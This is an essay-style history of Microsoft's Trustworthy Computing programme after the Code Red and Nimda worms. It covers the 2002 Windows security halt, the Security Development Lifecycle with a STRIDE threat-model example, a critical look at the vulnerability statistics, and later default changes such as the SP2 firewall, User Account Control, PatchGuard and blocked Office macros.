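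Code Red tried internet addresses at random and infected any machine it found running an unpatched copy of IIS, according to CAIDA's *Code Red*. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They cite an estimate that Code Red and its later strains did more than $2.6 billion in damage. Most of the victims were home users and small businesses. Some probably didn't know they had a web server, because IIS could be running on a Windows machine that nobody used as a server.

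Nimda followed in September. It spread by e-mail, through shared folders, from server to server, and from infected websites to their visitors. On computers with an older version of Internet Explorer, previewing the e-mail was enough to run the worm. It also entered through back doors that another worm, Code Red II, had left. CERT/CC (2001), an American centre that coordinated responses to such attacks, advised that the only safe way to recover was to wipe the disk and reinstall everything.

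Microsoft had already published patches for the flaws, and a spokesman said that companies which had installed them all were not hurt by Nimda. But John Pescatore of the consulting firm Gartner said that a company hit by both Code Red and Nimda had shown it couldn't keep up with IIS's security problems and should stop using IIS immediately. Gartner seldom told clients to avoid a particular product. Even before Code Red, the insurance underwriter J.S. Wurzler had begun charging clients up to 15% more if they used IIS, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Other insurers did not follow. The harm from insecure software had fallen on customers, but it was now starting to threaten Microsoft's sales too.

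The worms also came at a bad time for Microsoft, which was about to launch .NET, a platform for programs that exchange data over the internet. Businesses would have to trust Microsoft with more of their data than before. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reported that the Windows division reviewed its security programmes and held conference calls with major customers around the world in the last week of September and first week of October 2001.

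The .NET team then stopped all work except security. In Microsoft's twentieth-anniversary account, Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls that the team had asked him in October to look at some bugs it had found, and that they were serious enough to justify a pause. In December he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had written with David LeBlanc. Gates read it within days. He adopted a company-wide plan that Craig Mundie, another senior executive, was already working on.

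### What Gates asked for

Gates sent his memo to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. He called Trustworthy Computing the highest priority for everything Microsoft did, and said computing should become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. He wanted staff to fix a security problem rather than add a feature when they had to choose between the two. He also wanted products to be secure "right out of the box" and customers to get fixes automatically. Every developer would receive security training. The Windows division and the rest of the company would review their products as thoroughly as the developer-tools team had just reviewed its own, but the memo set no numerical targets.

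The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and mocked it. Gates had cited Outlook's new protection against e-mail viruses as an example, but The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry thought it had a better chance than the other two because it came from the top and applied to every product group.

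It probably mattered that the order came from Gates, since staff who had put features first had been doing what he wanted. Pescatore said years later that before 2001 Gates had been the biggest reason for Microsoft's security problems, because he believed customers wanted ease of use more than security.

### The halt in Windows development

Microsoft used the .NET team's pause as the model for Windows, which had a much larger team and much older code. Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the preparations to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Senior managers approved a plan in December. In January the security staff wrote training courses and built a database in which an individual developer would sign off on each Windows file. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 staff in ten sessions in a room that held 950.

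On 1 February the Windows developers stopped adding features. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reports that program managers reviewed their feature specifications, developers their code, and testers their test plans. They started with threat models, structured lists of the ways someone could attack each part of a system, and used them to decide what to examine most carefully. By the end of March they had changed some designs and begun fixing the flaws they had found. The remaining fixes went into the normal development cycle.

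Microsoft had planned for the halt to last a month. Gates wrote in an e-mail to customers on 18 July, which a subscriber forwarded to the Linux users' group KCLUG (2002), that it had taken nearly twice as long as planned and cost more than $100 million. That is about $12,000 for each engineer. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, took the figure to cover six months of security spending, most of it on the halt. Either way, Microsoft could easily afford it, having just reported a quarterly profit of over $1.5 billion. The time may have been harder to give up than the money. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks, perhaps because he included some of the repair work. Lipner had expected the server version of Windows that the team was building to be out by the end of 2002, but it came out in April 2003 as Windows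 Server 2003.

Between March and July 2002, the teams for Office, SQL Server, Exchange and several other products each paused development for one to two months. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) reported that Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch of Windows Server 2003 that the company had invested $200 million in Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft was also issuing patches that week, and MCPmag expected no slowdown for several years.

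Most of this work went into Microsoft's own code, but some affected programs Microsoft did not write. Windows came with large amounts of sample code, which outside developers copied into their own programs with as few changes as possible. Lipner's team gave this code the highest priority in the review, since an insecure example could end up in many other companies' products. Microsoft also compiled the new Windows with an option that makes a common kind of attack more likely to crash a program than to take it over. Any developer using Microsoft's compiler could turn on the same option.

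### The Security Development Lifecycle, stage by stage

Microsoft used the two-month halt to do work that should have been spread over a product's whole development. Its leaders approved the SDL as a permanent process in 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The SDL became compulsory for software that handles personal data, connects to a network, or is likely to be used in an organisation. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives games for very young children as an example of exempt software.

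Suppose a Microsoft team is building a server program that collects sales figures from a company's salespeople over the internet. Its engineers must first take a security course and repeat it every year. Lipner and Howard found that most new graduates did not know how to write secure software. Even those who had studied security were more likely to have learned about cryptography than about the coding errors that attackers exploit.

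When the team sets the product's requirements, a central security group assigns the team an adviser, called the "security buddy". The adviser reviews the team's plans and warns its managers if the security work is falling behind.

In the design stage, the team lists the program's attack surface, meaning the parts that an attacker can reach, and builds threat models. Only features that nearly all users need should be on by default, and they should run with as few privileges as possible. The team may also set extra conditions for release, such as a certain period without new flaws reported by outsiders.

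Then the engineers write the code. A typical danger is the buffer overrun. If the program sets aside 64 bytes for a salesperson's name and copies in whatever arrives, a 200-byte name overwrites adjacent memory, and a carefully constructed one can make the server run an attacker's instructions. C's strcpy function copies text without checking that it fits. Microsoft banned strcpy and similar functions from new code and gave its developers safer replacements. It also scanned code for overruns and other common errors with the tools PREfix and PREfast. Testers "fuzzed" the program by feeding it malformed input to make it fail. Because the tools missed some errors, trained developers still had to read the code.

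During public testing, the team holds a security push, a smaller version of the 2002 halt, in which it also reviews old code carried over from earlier versions. Lipner and Howard admit that this timing was an accident, since Windows happened to be in public testing when Microsoft ordered the halt. They kept the push there because reviewers could then examine the finished product.

Two to six months before completion, the central security group conducts the Final Security Review. It interviews the team, rechecks bugs the team dismissed as harmless, and tests the program for flaws recently found in similar software. For a major release, staff or outside contractors also try to break in. According to O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a chapter of Howard and Lipner's book on the SDL, a product must pass this review before it can ship. Their earlier paper describes the review less strictly, as a way to show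 top managers how well the product would withstand attack. But it also says a team whose product still has a pattern of flaws should return to the stage that failed, which would normally delay the release.

After release, the team investigates each reported flaw to find the mistake that caused it. If a scanning tool should have caught the mistake, Microsoft improves the tool.

Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process and penetration testing one of the least valuable. If testers find many flaws just before release, earlier stages have gone wrong. The ranking was the staff's opinion, and they had not measured the effect of each stage separately. Lipner later argued in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* that much of the SDL's success came from helping developers write secure code.

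### A small threat model

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) records that Microsoft had a written method for threat modelling by 1999. The 2002 push and the SDL made it part of engineers' required work. The method sorts threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

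Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, explain it with the sales system of an imaginary company called Fabrikam. Salespeople send their accounting files from laptops to a collection program on Fabrikam's server, and the program stores the results in a database. The team first draws the system as a diagram. It then checks each part against the categories that apply to it:

- people and outside systems: spoofing and repudiation;
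- connections: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service;
- stored data: the same three as connections;
- programs: all six.

A diagram with one salesperson, one program, one database and the two connections between them gives 17 threats to consider. The company also wants weekly reports, but nobody in the diagram reads the database. Hernan and colleagues warn designers to look for this kind of gap. Adding a manager who reads the reports, and the connection that carries them, brings the total to 22.

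The table gives one threat from each category, with a typical defence.

| Category | What could happen at Fabrikam | A defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A rival company's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the files | The server proves its identity with a certificate |
| Tampering | Someone changes a file on its way across the internet | The connection detects altered data |
| Repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it | The server keeps a protected log of every submission |
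| Information disclosure | An employee reads customers' card numbers in the database | Only staff who need the numbers can read them |
| Denial of service | An attacker makes the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter | The server limits requests, and a second server stands by |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed file makes the collection program run an attacker's code | The program checks its input and runs with few privileges |

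The team then ranks the threats. The connection from the laptops crosses the internet, so it deserves more effort than the one between the program and a database on the same machine. That ranking can change if someone moves the database to another computer.

A completed table does not prove the system is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that there is no established way to measure how good a threat model is. The method mainly makes designers consider threats they would otherwise forget.

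### Whether the products had fewer flaws

Microsoft's main evidence is a comparison of Windows Server 2003, which went through the halt and an early version of the final review, with Windows 2000, which did not. In the first 320 days after each release, Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins (public notices announcing patches) rated "critical" or "important" for Windows 2000 Server and nine for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78%. Lipner and Howard compared the full year after each release, for which eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 62 and 24, a fall of 61%. Howard also told Microsoft's press office that the newer system had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year.

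These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 320-day and one-year counts used the same rules, Windows Server 2003 would have needed 15 bulletins in 45 days after nine in the previous 320. Microsoft probably counted different things. All three comparisons show a large fall, but its size depends on the method.

Lipner and Howard compared SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000 before and after each product's service pack, an update that included the fixes from its security push. They counted security bulletins for 24 months on each side of the update for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange, and reported significant improvements in both. Comparing each product with itself avoids comparing products of different sizes. However, researchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the number of reports may fall as a product ages even if its maker does no extra security work.

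The evidence for Windows Vista, the first desktop version built fully under the SDL, is weaker. Softpedia's *And the Security Development Lifecycle victory* credits the SDL with cutting vulnerabilities "by as much as 50%" in products that include Vista and Windows Server 2008, but it doesn't give the counting method.

All these comparisons count only the flaws that people found and reported, and some flaws remain hidden for years. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, an audit of leaked Windows 2000 source code, matched four of its findings directly to separately published vulnerabilities and linked 20 others to similar published flaws. Two of those were from 2016, and another researcher had found them by reading leaked code from a related version of Windows.

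Suppose a product has N flaws and outsiders find and report a share p of them in the first year. The published count is then

count = N × p.

The SDL is meant to reduce the number of flaws in the software, but the count would also fall if outsiders found a smaller share of them. If the share they found in Windows Server 2003 was half that in Windows 2000, a drop from 62 to 24 would mean the number of flaws had fallen by only 23%. If the share was twice as large, the number would have fallen by 81%.

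There was reason to expect a higher p for Windows Server 2003, since the worms had drawn attention to Windows security and more people were looking for flaws. If it also contained more code, as new versions usually do, that was another reason to expect more flaws. Both points make Microsoft's result more impressive.

Other differences favoured the newer system. It shared much of its code with Windows 2000, so it benefited from three years of fixes to flaws that other people had found in that code. Businesses also tend to adopt a new server system slowly, which gives attackers less reason to study it in its first year. The counting rules may have helped too. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and in 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches monthly, which makes it easier to combine fixes in one bulletin. Howard's count of individual vulnerabilities avoids that problem, but Microsoft rated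 the severity of the flaws itself, including those in Windows 2000, which it had released before it had a formal rating system.

For the company as a whole, bulletins rose from 60 in 2001 to 72 in 2002, the year of the halt, then fell to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. The rise may have come from people looking harder for flaws rather than from Microsoft's software getting worse.

Lipner and Howard also describe a better test, in which Microsoft took flaws that outsiders had reported in older versions of Windows and checked whether the same attacks would work on the version it was developing. Because both versions faced the same attacks, the result doesn't depend on how hard people looked for flaws in each one. Microsoft found that changes already planned for Windows XP Service Pack 2 blocked a significant number of attacks on earlier versions. But Microsoft did the checking itself, and the paper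 gives no total.

In the same paper, Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to make conclusive claims about the SDL, yet they conclude that it is effective. Their evidence better supports the more cautious statement. Windows Server 2003 came out before the SDL was a formal process, so its results are evidence for the halt, the final review and Microsoft's decision to switch off some features. Switching off a feature protects most customers from its flaws without fixing them. Lipner and Howard report only one bulletin in two years for the new version of IIS, for a flaw in a component that Windows did not install by default.

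Outside analysts looking back in 2008 thought Microsoft had changed. In Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft* (2008), Khalid Kark of Forrester Research said the company had made considerable progress but had trouble convincing buyers. Pescatore, who had told companies to abandon IIS, said Microsoft now considered security when judging its product managers and deciding whether a product was ready. Their opinions carry some weight because neither worked for Microsoft, but they were describing how the company worked and had not counted flaws. Researchers at a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, still listed measuring the results of such work as an open problem.

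So Microsoft's server products probably had fewer serious flaws, or at least fewer that attackers could easily reach. The published counts cannot show how large the improvement was or which stages of the SDL produced it.

### Schneier's seven criteria

The week after Gates's memo, Bruce Schneier published a list of changes that outsiders could use to judge whether Microsoft was sincere. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) groups the changes under seven headings. The table gives examples of what he asked for and what Microsoft did.

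| Criterion | Changes Schneier asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data from code | No scripts in e-mail, no macros stored in Office documents | Outlook blocked unsafe attachments, but Office documents could still contain macros |
| Safer default settings | Install as few features as possible | New versions of Windows disabled many features until users needed them |
| Separate services | Let users install only the functions they need | Microsoft planned a setup tool that asked customers how they would use a server |
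| Secure software | Fewer services with full control of the machine, no automatic updates until they are safe | Many services got fewer privileges, and Microsoft expanded automatic updates |
| Transparency | Better audit records, no more Registry (Windows' central store of settings) | Microsoft released a tool that finds insecure settings, but kept the Registry |
| Early publication | Publish new protocols a year before using them | The SDL had no such rule |
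| Outside researchers | Reward them, and let an independent body assess their reports | Microsoft held a conference for them in 2005 and began giving awards in 2011, but assessed reports itself |

Microsoft did best at changing its own working methods and the settings of new products. It did less where a change would have affected customers' existing files or revealed its designs to competitors. Removing macros from Office documents, for instance, would have broken many spreadsheets that businesses relied on.

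Schneier's advice on automatic updates looks mistaken in hindsight. He feared that faulty patches would damage computers and that attackers would take over the update system. But Code Red and Nimda had spread through flaws that many customers hadn't patched, even though Microsoft had already released the fixes. Waiting for a perfect update system would probably have been more dangerous than accepting those risks, particularly for home users.

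Schneier wrote that results are what matter in security, yet most of his criteria concern what Microsoft should do. He had good reason, because nobody can count the flaws that remain in a new version of Windows, while anyone can check whether it installs a web server by default. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, said in eWeek's *New Security Rules to Raise Windows* that the company was itself struggling to find a way to score its products' security. He asked what it meant when a developer said he had reviewed his code.

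Microsoft's relations with outside researchers improved slowly. Schneier had accused the company of threatening and insulting them, but by January 2022 it had paid them more than $40 million for their work. It never set up the independent body he wanted, which could also have counted the flaws in Windows before and after 2002 so that customers did not have to rely on Microsoft's figures.

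## Safer defaults in Windows and Office, and what they broke

The SDL changed how Microsoft wrote its own code, but changes to the defaults in Windows and Office also put pressure on other software makers. A program that relied on an old setting could stop working, and its maker then had to change the program or tell customers how to turn off the protection.

| Year | Product | Old default | New default |
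|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Windows Server 2003 | Windows installed and started a web server | Most editions left it out |
| 2004 | Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Firewall off | Firewall on |
| 2006 | Windows Vista | An administrator's programs had full control of the computer | They had limited rights until the user approved more |
| 2006 | 64-bit Windows Vista | Security products could alter the core of Windows | Windows blocked the alterations |
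| 2022 | Office | One click ran the macros in a downloaded file | The button disappeared |

### The web server in Windows Server 2003

Windows 2000 Server installed and started IIS, the web server that Code Red attacked, by default, according to ServerWatch's *IIS 6.0*. Microsoft left IIS out of the default installation of the Standard, Enterprise and Datacenter editions of Windows Server 2003, according to its *Overview of the Securing Web Sites and Applications Process*. The Web Edition, which existed to run websites, still included it.

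A new installation of IIS 6.0 could serve little more than static pages. Microsoft's *IIS Installs in a Locked-Down Mode* lists the features that were off, including ASP and ASP.NET, which build pages on request. If a shop moved its website to IIS 6.0, its "About us" page might load while its product search failed until the administrator turned ASP on. Some sites also needed new code. Microsoft's *Security Changes in IIS 6.0* describes a change to "parent paths" that stopped a page's script from using two dots to reach a file in the folder above its own.

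According to ServerWatch's *Exploring Windows 2003 Security*, upgrading a server from Windows 2000 to Windows Server 2003 disabled the IIS web service if IIS still had its default settings. This was a reasonable test, since an owner who had never changed a setting probably wasn't running a website.

Singer (2003) reported in *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* that the new system would also block remote logons through accounts with blank passwords by default.

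The effect of the IIS defaults alone is hard to judge because Microsoft had also reviewed the new version's code. The defaults reached only customers who bought and installed Windows Server 2003, so a company that stayed on Windows 2000 kept the old ones.

### Blaster and the Windows XP firewall

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in RPC, the service that lets one Windows computer ask another to run a function. On 11 August a worm called Blaster began to spread through the flaw. Users didn't have to open anything to catch it, and in the first few hours the number of infected computers doubled about every nine minutes. Monitoring of unused internet addresses detected more than 100,000 infected machines in the first week. The total was probably much higher, because Microsoft said its removal tool helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004.

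Since 2001, Windows XP had included a firewall that could have kept Blaster out, but it was usually off. Three days after the worm appeared, Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* that Microsoft would turn the firewall on in new copies of XP. Lipner told *The New York Times* that leaving it off had probably been the right decision in 2001. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of Trustworthy Computing, welcomed the news because Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

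Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free Windows XP update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on for existing users as well as new ones. Changing only new copies would have left most XP users unprotected.

The firewall keeps a list of the traffic it will let in. When the computer sends a request, the firewall adds an entry so that the reply can get through. It silently drops any incoming traffic that matches no entry. Web browsers and e-mail programs worked as before because the user's computer always starts the exchange, but the firewall broke programs that wait for other computers to contact them. For example, friends could no longer connect to a multiplayer game hosted on the user's computer until the firewall had an exception for the game.

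Microsoft gave software makers a way for their programs to request an exception automatically. If a program didn't do this, Windows prompted the user to unblock it, keep blocking it or decide later. Windows showed no prompt for background services, so an administrator had to add their exceptions by hand. Makers of these services had a stronger reason to update them, because customers would otherwise see only that the product had stopped working.

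*Part 2* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) lists 15 of Microsoft's own management tools that could fail when an administrator used them to manage another computer, because SP2's firewall by default blocked the port they needed. SP2 also turned off the Messenger service by default. Some programs relied on it to display notices to users, and Microsoft advised developers to find another method.

SP2 also limited who could use DCOM, a system through which programs accept commands from other computers. Previously, each program set its own rules, and many gave access to anyone. An ordinary installation of XP had about 150 DCOM components, and administrators had no practical way to check them all or override a weak setting. With SP2, Windows applied a minimum standard before the program's own rules. This protected users even if the program's maker did nothing, whereas the firewall could not guarantee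 such protection once a user had clicked "Unblock".

Microsoft expected Windows XP SP2 to break programs. In Microsoft's *Windows XP SP2 RC1 Preview*, a developer on the networking team recalls that people would have to think hard about how and when to install the update. Many teams had brought forward security changes they had planned for the next version of Windows.

*Windows XP SP2's Trail of Broken Apps* (Bekker, 2004) reports that by 19 August 2004 Microsoft had listed 47 programs that seemed to stop working under SP2 and 38 that behaved differently. The 47 included Microsoft's SQL Server and Visual Studio .NET, the backup program Veritas Backup Exec, and security products from Symantec and McAfee. The true number was higher, since Microsoft had acknowledged problems with several of its own products that were on neither list. A Microsoft manager said the company had worked with other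 software makers for nine months to prepare, but would not compromise on security to avoid breaking programs.

Companies that needed more time could use a tool that stopped Windows from downloading SP2 automatically. The tool had expired by 12 April 2005, according to Microsoft's *Temporarily Disabling Delivery of Windows XP Service Pack 2 Through Windows Update* (2004). Even then, SP2 installed only after a user clicked on a message.

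### Whether the update reduced infections

Microsoft's best evidence comes from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that Windows downloaded and ran each month on computers with automatic updates turned on. By March 2006 it had cleaned 5.7 million PCs. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that 89% of them had SP2. But computers with SP2 also ran the tool far more often than others. When Microsoft adjusted for the number of runs, SP2's share of the removals fell to 3%, while the original XP and Service Pack 1 together had 63%. On average, the two older versions had about ten times SP2's infection rate.

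InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* quotes a similar, earlier claim by Microsoft that SP2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely than other XP users to catch some of the most common malware.

The figures reflect the whole SP2 update and the kind of person who installed it, not only the firewall. Matthew Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report on the tool, said that SP2 users were more likely to have automatic updates on and probably took fewer risks online. SP2 also contained patches, including one for the flaw that Blaster exploited.

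*Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported in December 2005 that Microsoft was still removing between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster each day. The original XP accounted for 79% of removals, Service Pack 1 for 21%, and SP2 for almost none. Braverman was surprised to find any copies on SP2 and suspected that other malware had put them there.

### Free updates, old discs and pirated copies

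Microsoft had distributed more than 218 million copies of SP2 by July 2005. Because the update was free to existing Windows users, and not just included with new copies, software makers had to assume within a year that a large share of their customers had the firewall on. eWeek quotes a Microsoft manager who said that 200 million consumers were receiving patches automatically, and who credited those patches, the firewall and greater use of antivirus software for a year with little worm activity.

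Old copies of Windows limited SP2's effect. People who reinstalled XP from its original disc went back to a version with the firewall off and the Blaster flaw unpatched, and Microsoft's Jason Garms believed this explained the hundreds of daily removals. Braverman thought some infected computers would never get an update, and called them "eternal carriers" of the worm. SP2 also did not protect older systems such as Windows 98.

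Microsoft had a commercial reason to refuse updates to unlicensed copies. Schneier (2004) argued in *Microsoft's Actions Speak Louder Than Words* that refusing them would also hurt paying customers, because infected computers attack everyone else. He compared internet security to controlling malaria, which a community can do only by draining all the swamps. He took Microsoft's refusal as proof that it still put profit ahead of security.

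Microsoft planned to block SP2 on some pirated copies of Windows, not on all of them as Schneier believed. BBC News' *Microsoft bars Windows pirates* (2004) reported that the update would not work with the most widely pirated versions. In a statement printed in Loose Wire Blog's *Microsoft, Pirates Keys and SP2*, Microsoft said it expected nearly all XP users to have access to the update, with genuine copies or not, and that it would block only a small set of pirated product keys. Both descriptions can be true, because thousands of people can install Windows with the same leaked key, so blocking a few keys could still leave many computers without the firewall.

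A year later Microsoft had accepted much of Schneier's reasoning. From 26 July 2005, users had to prove that their copy was genuine before they could download most updates, but security patches remained available to everyone. David Lazar, the Microsoft director in charge, told Galli (2005), in *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies*, that the company was trading some sales for "the public health on the Internet". The trade mattered because piracy was common. An industry study at the time put the share of pirated software at 36% worldwide and 22% in the United States.

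### Vista's prompts and the programs that caused them

A firewall does little against a malicious program that the user has already run. On XP, such a program usually got full control of the computer, because most people outside large companies used an administrator account. This was still common in Vista's time. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that 75% of machines in the first half of 2008 had a single account with full administrator rights.

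Software makers had come to rely on users having administrator accounts. Many programs changed system settings or saved files in protected folders when they didn't need to, so they failed for anyone with a limited account. Families and businesses therefore had a reason to keep using administrator accounts, which left software makers with little incentive to fix their programs.

User Account Control (UAC), introduced with Vista, was meant to break this circle. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates one token with ordinary rights and another with full rights. A token records what the user's programs may do. Programs start with the ordinary token, and if one needs more rights, Windows asks for permission on a protected screen that malware can't imitate. An administrator only has to click, while a person with a limited account must enter an administrator's password. To keep some older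 programs working, UAC also redirects their changes from protected places to a copy belonging to the user, which Microsoft's *User Account Control* calls file system and registry virtualization.

At a security conference in April 2008, David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, said its purpose was "to annoy users". CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reports that Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and software makers to stop writing programs that required administrator rights, and Cross said "we needed a heavy hammer to do it". Microsoft hoped that if an accounting program caused a prompt each time it opened, customers would blame the program's maker, but many blamed Vista instead.

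The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 in the months after Vista's release to 168,149 in August 2008, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, counting a session as the time from login to logout, up to 24 hours.

Some of the drop in prompts would have happened anyway because, as Fathi points out, people install programs and change settings most when a computer is new. The figures also don't follow a fixed group of users or programs. The list of the 50 most frequent prompts is better evidence that software makers responded. Microsoft's own components caused 17 of them in the original Vista and 29 after its first service pack, even though Microsoft had reduced some of its prompts in the meantime. Fathi explains that other companies had worked hard to remove theirs. Windows itself still caused about 40% of all prompts.

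UAC did less to make users careful. Home administrators approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. Fathi worried that they were clicking out of habit, which can also happen when AI agents keep asking for approval. Most requests were presumably legitimate, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in one Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With a redesigned prompt, 83% could explain why they had seen it.

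Some of UAC's protection worked however the user answered its prompts. In October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw that an attacker could exploit on XP without logging in, while Vista by default required a login first. Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008) explains that the work on UAC had given every connection an integrity level. Anonymous connections were "Untrusted", and the vulnerable service accepted only "Low" or above. Windows made this check even if the owner had turned the prompts off.

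According to Cross, 88% of Vista users kept UAC on. Microsoft still relaxed the default in Windows 7. The new default, as described in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, prompted users when a program tried to change the computer, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves.

### The dispute over the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the computer. Security companies had been altering the Windows kernel so that their products could watch what other programs did. Malware could use similar techniques to hide. PatchGuard, a feature of the 64-bit editions of Vista, blocked both uses.

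Symantec and McAfee complained that PatchGuard would stop their products from detecting intruders and suspicious behaviour. CRN's *Microsoft Stands Firm On PatchGuard* reported that they argued Microsoft's decisions would make Vista less safe. In September 2006 Symantec sent representatives to lobby the European Union. Virus Bulletin's *Vista issues worry vendors* (2006) reported that Symantec was less worried about the kernel than about Windows Security Center, which warned users about problems such as a disabled firewall and competed with Symantec's own control panel.

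These companies also had a commercial reason to worry, because Microsoft now sold its own security product, OneCare, and Vista's opening screen linked to it. A rule that weakened rival products could therefore help Microsoft's sales, even if Microsoft intended the rule to improve security.

Microsoft announced its concessions on 13 October 2006, and its general counsel, Brad Smith, explained them at a press conference (Microsoft, *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*, 2006). A rival's control panel could now signal to Windows that it would handle a particular warning, and Windows would then not show its own. If the user removed the rival product, the Windows warning would return, so the user would always have one source of warnings. Microsoft also put a link to other companies' security products next to its own.

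Microsoft conceded less on the kernel. It kept PatchGuard and promised new interfaces that would let security products work without altering the kernel. Redmond Channel Partner's *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code* (2006) described the concession as a way for rivals to bypass or disable Vista's features, which went further than Smith's account. McAfee complained that it had asked for details and received no answer. eWeek's *Microsoft Meeting with Security ISVs over Vista Kernel* reported that Symantec and McAfee also objected to the lack of a timetable. Cherry's *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (2007) reported that Microsoft released a first draft of the interfaces in December, after business customers were due to receive Vista.

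The European Commission's position was that it had given no "green light" to any of this and that Microsoft alone was responsible for obeying competition law (Agence Europe, 2006). Microsoft therefore had to judge for itself how far it could restrict rivals, and it risked a fine if it judged wrongly.

PatchGuard stopped other companies from altering the kernel, but they could still run their own drivers inside it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its driver, and Windows with it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many kept crashing as they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

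A Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system, because of a 2009 agreement with the European Commission. But the agreement only required Microsoft to give other security companies the same access to Windows that its own security products had. Microsoft could still move other companies' products out of the kernel if it moved its own out too.

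Microsoft has since worked towards that. It met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how their products could do more outside the kernel, and in June 2025 it announced that selected partners, including CrowdStrike, would soon receive a test version of Windows that let them try this. Windows should be able to keep running if a security product outside the kernel fails. The security companies have to rebuild their products, as they did for Vista, but the outage gave them much more reason to cooperate.

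### Macros in downloaded Office files

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Businesses use macros to automate spreadsheets, but criminals also use them to install malware. For years Office showed a yellow bar above a document with macros, and the user could run them by clicking "Enable Content". Criminals added text to the document telling the victim to click it.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and three other Office programs for Windows would block macros in files from the internet, which Office would identify by a hidden label that Windows attaches to downloaded files. The new warning bar was red and had no button to run the macros. A user could still remove the label in the file's properties, but that took several steps, and an attacker would find it much harder to talk a victim through them.

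The change also blocked legitimate files. A supplier that e-mailed customers an order form with macros now had to sign the macros digitally and get customers to trust the signature, or ask them to remove the label. Some companies had trouble with files on their own cloud storage, which Office could treat as part of the internet. In early July, after the change had reached some users, Microsoft withdrew it because of complaints. Security specialists then objected. Microsoft published clearer instructions and resumed the change later that month.

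Attackers had started to adapt before then. Proofpoint, a company that filters e-mail for businesses, found that criminals' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most users did not yet have the new default, so its announcement and an earlier one about an older type of Excel macro seem to have contributed to the drop.

Over the same months, Proofpoint saw campaigns using other kinds of attachment, such as shortcuts and disk images, rise by nearly 175%. A disk image is a single file that holds other files. Windows labelled the image when the user downloaded it, but not the document inside, so Office couldn't detect that the document came from the internet. Microsoft fixed this for one common type of disk image in November 2022. Proofpoint's figures show that the default made criminals change their methods, but not how many people it protected,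 because Proofpoint counted campaigns and not infections.

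## How far Microsoft's practices spread and how well they lasted

Microsoft could order its own engineers to follow the SDL, but other companies could choose whether to copy it. Fewer flaws in Microsoft's own products are therefore not evidence that the company changed the industry.

### How the SDL reached other companies

Lipner and Howard described the SDL publicly in 2005, and Microsoft published its guidance in 2008. It later released some of its engineers' tools, including one for drawing threat models and one that checks code for common mistakes. These releases made the SDL easier to copy, but adopting it still takes far more work than installing a free website certificate, which takes minutes. A software company has to train its developers, spend time on reviews, sometimes delay a release, and adapt the process to its own products. Even inside Microsoft, some teams complained that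 the SDL was too focused on Windows.

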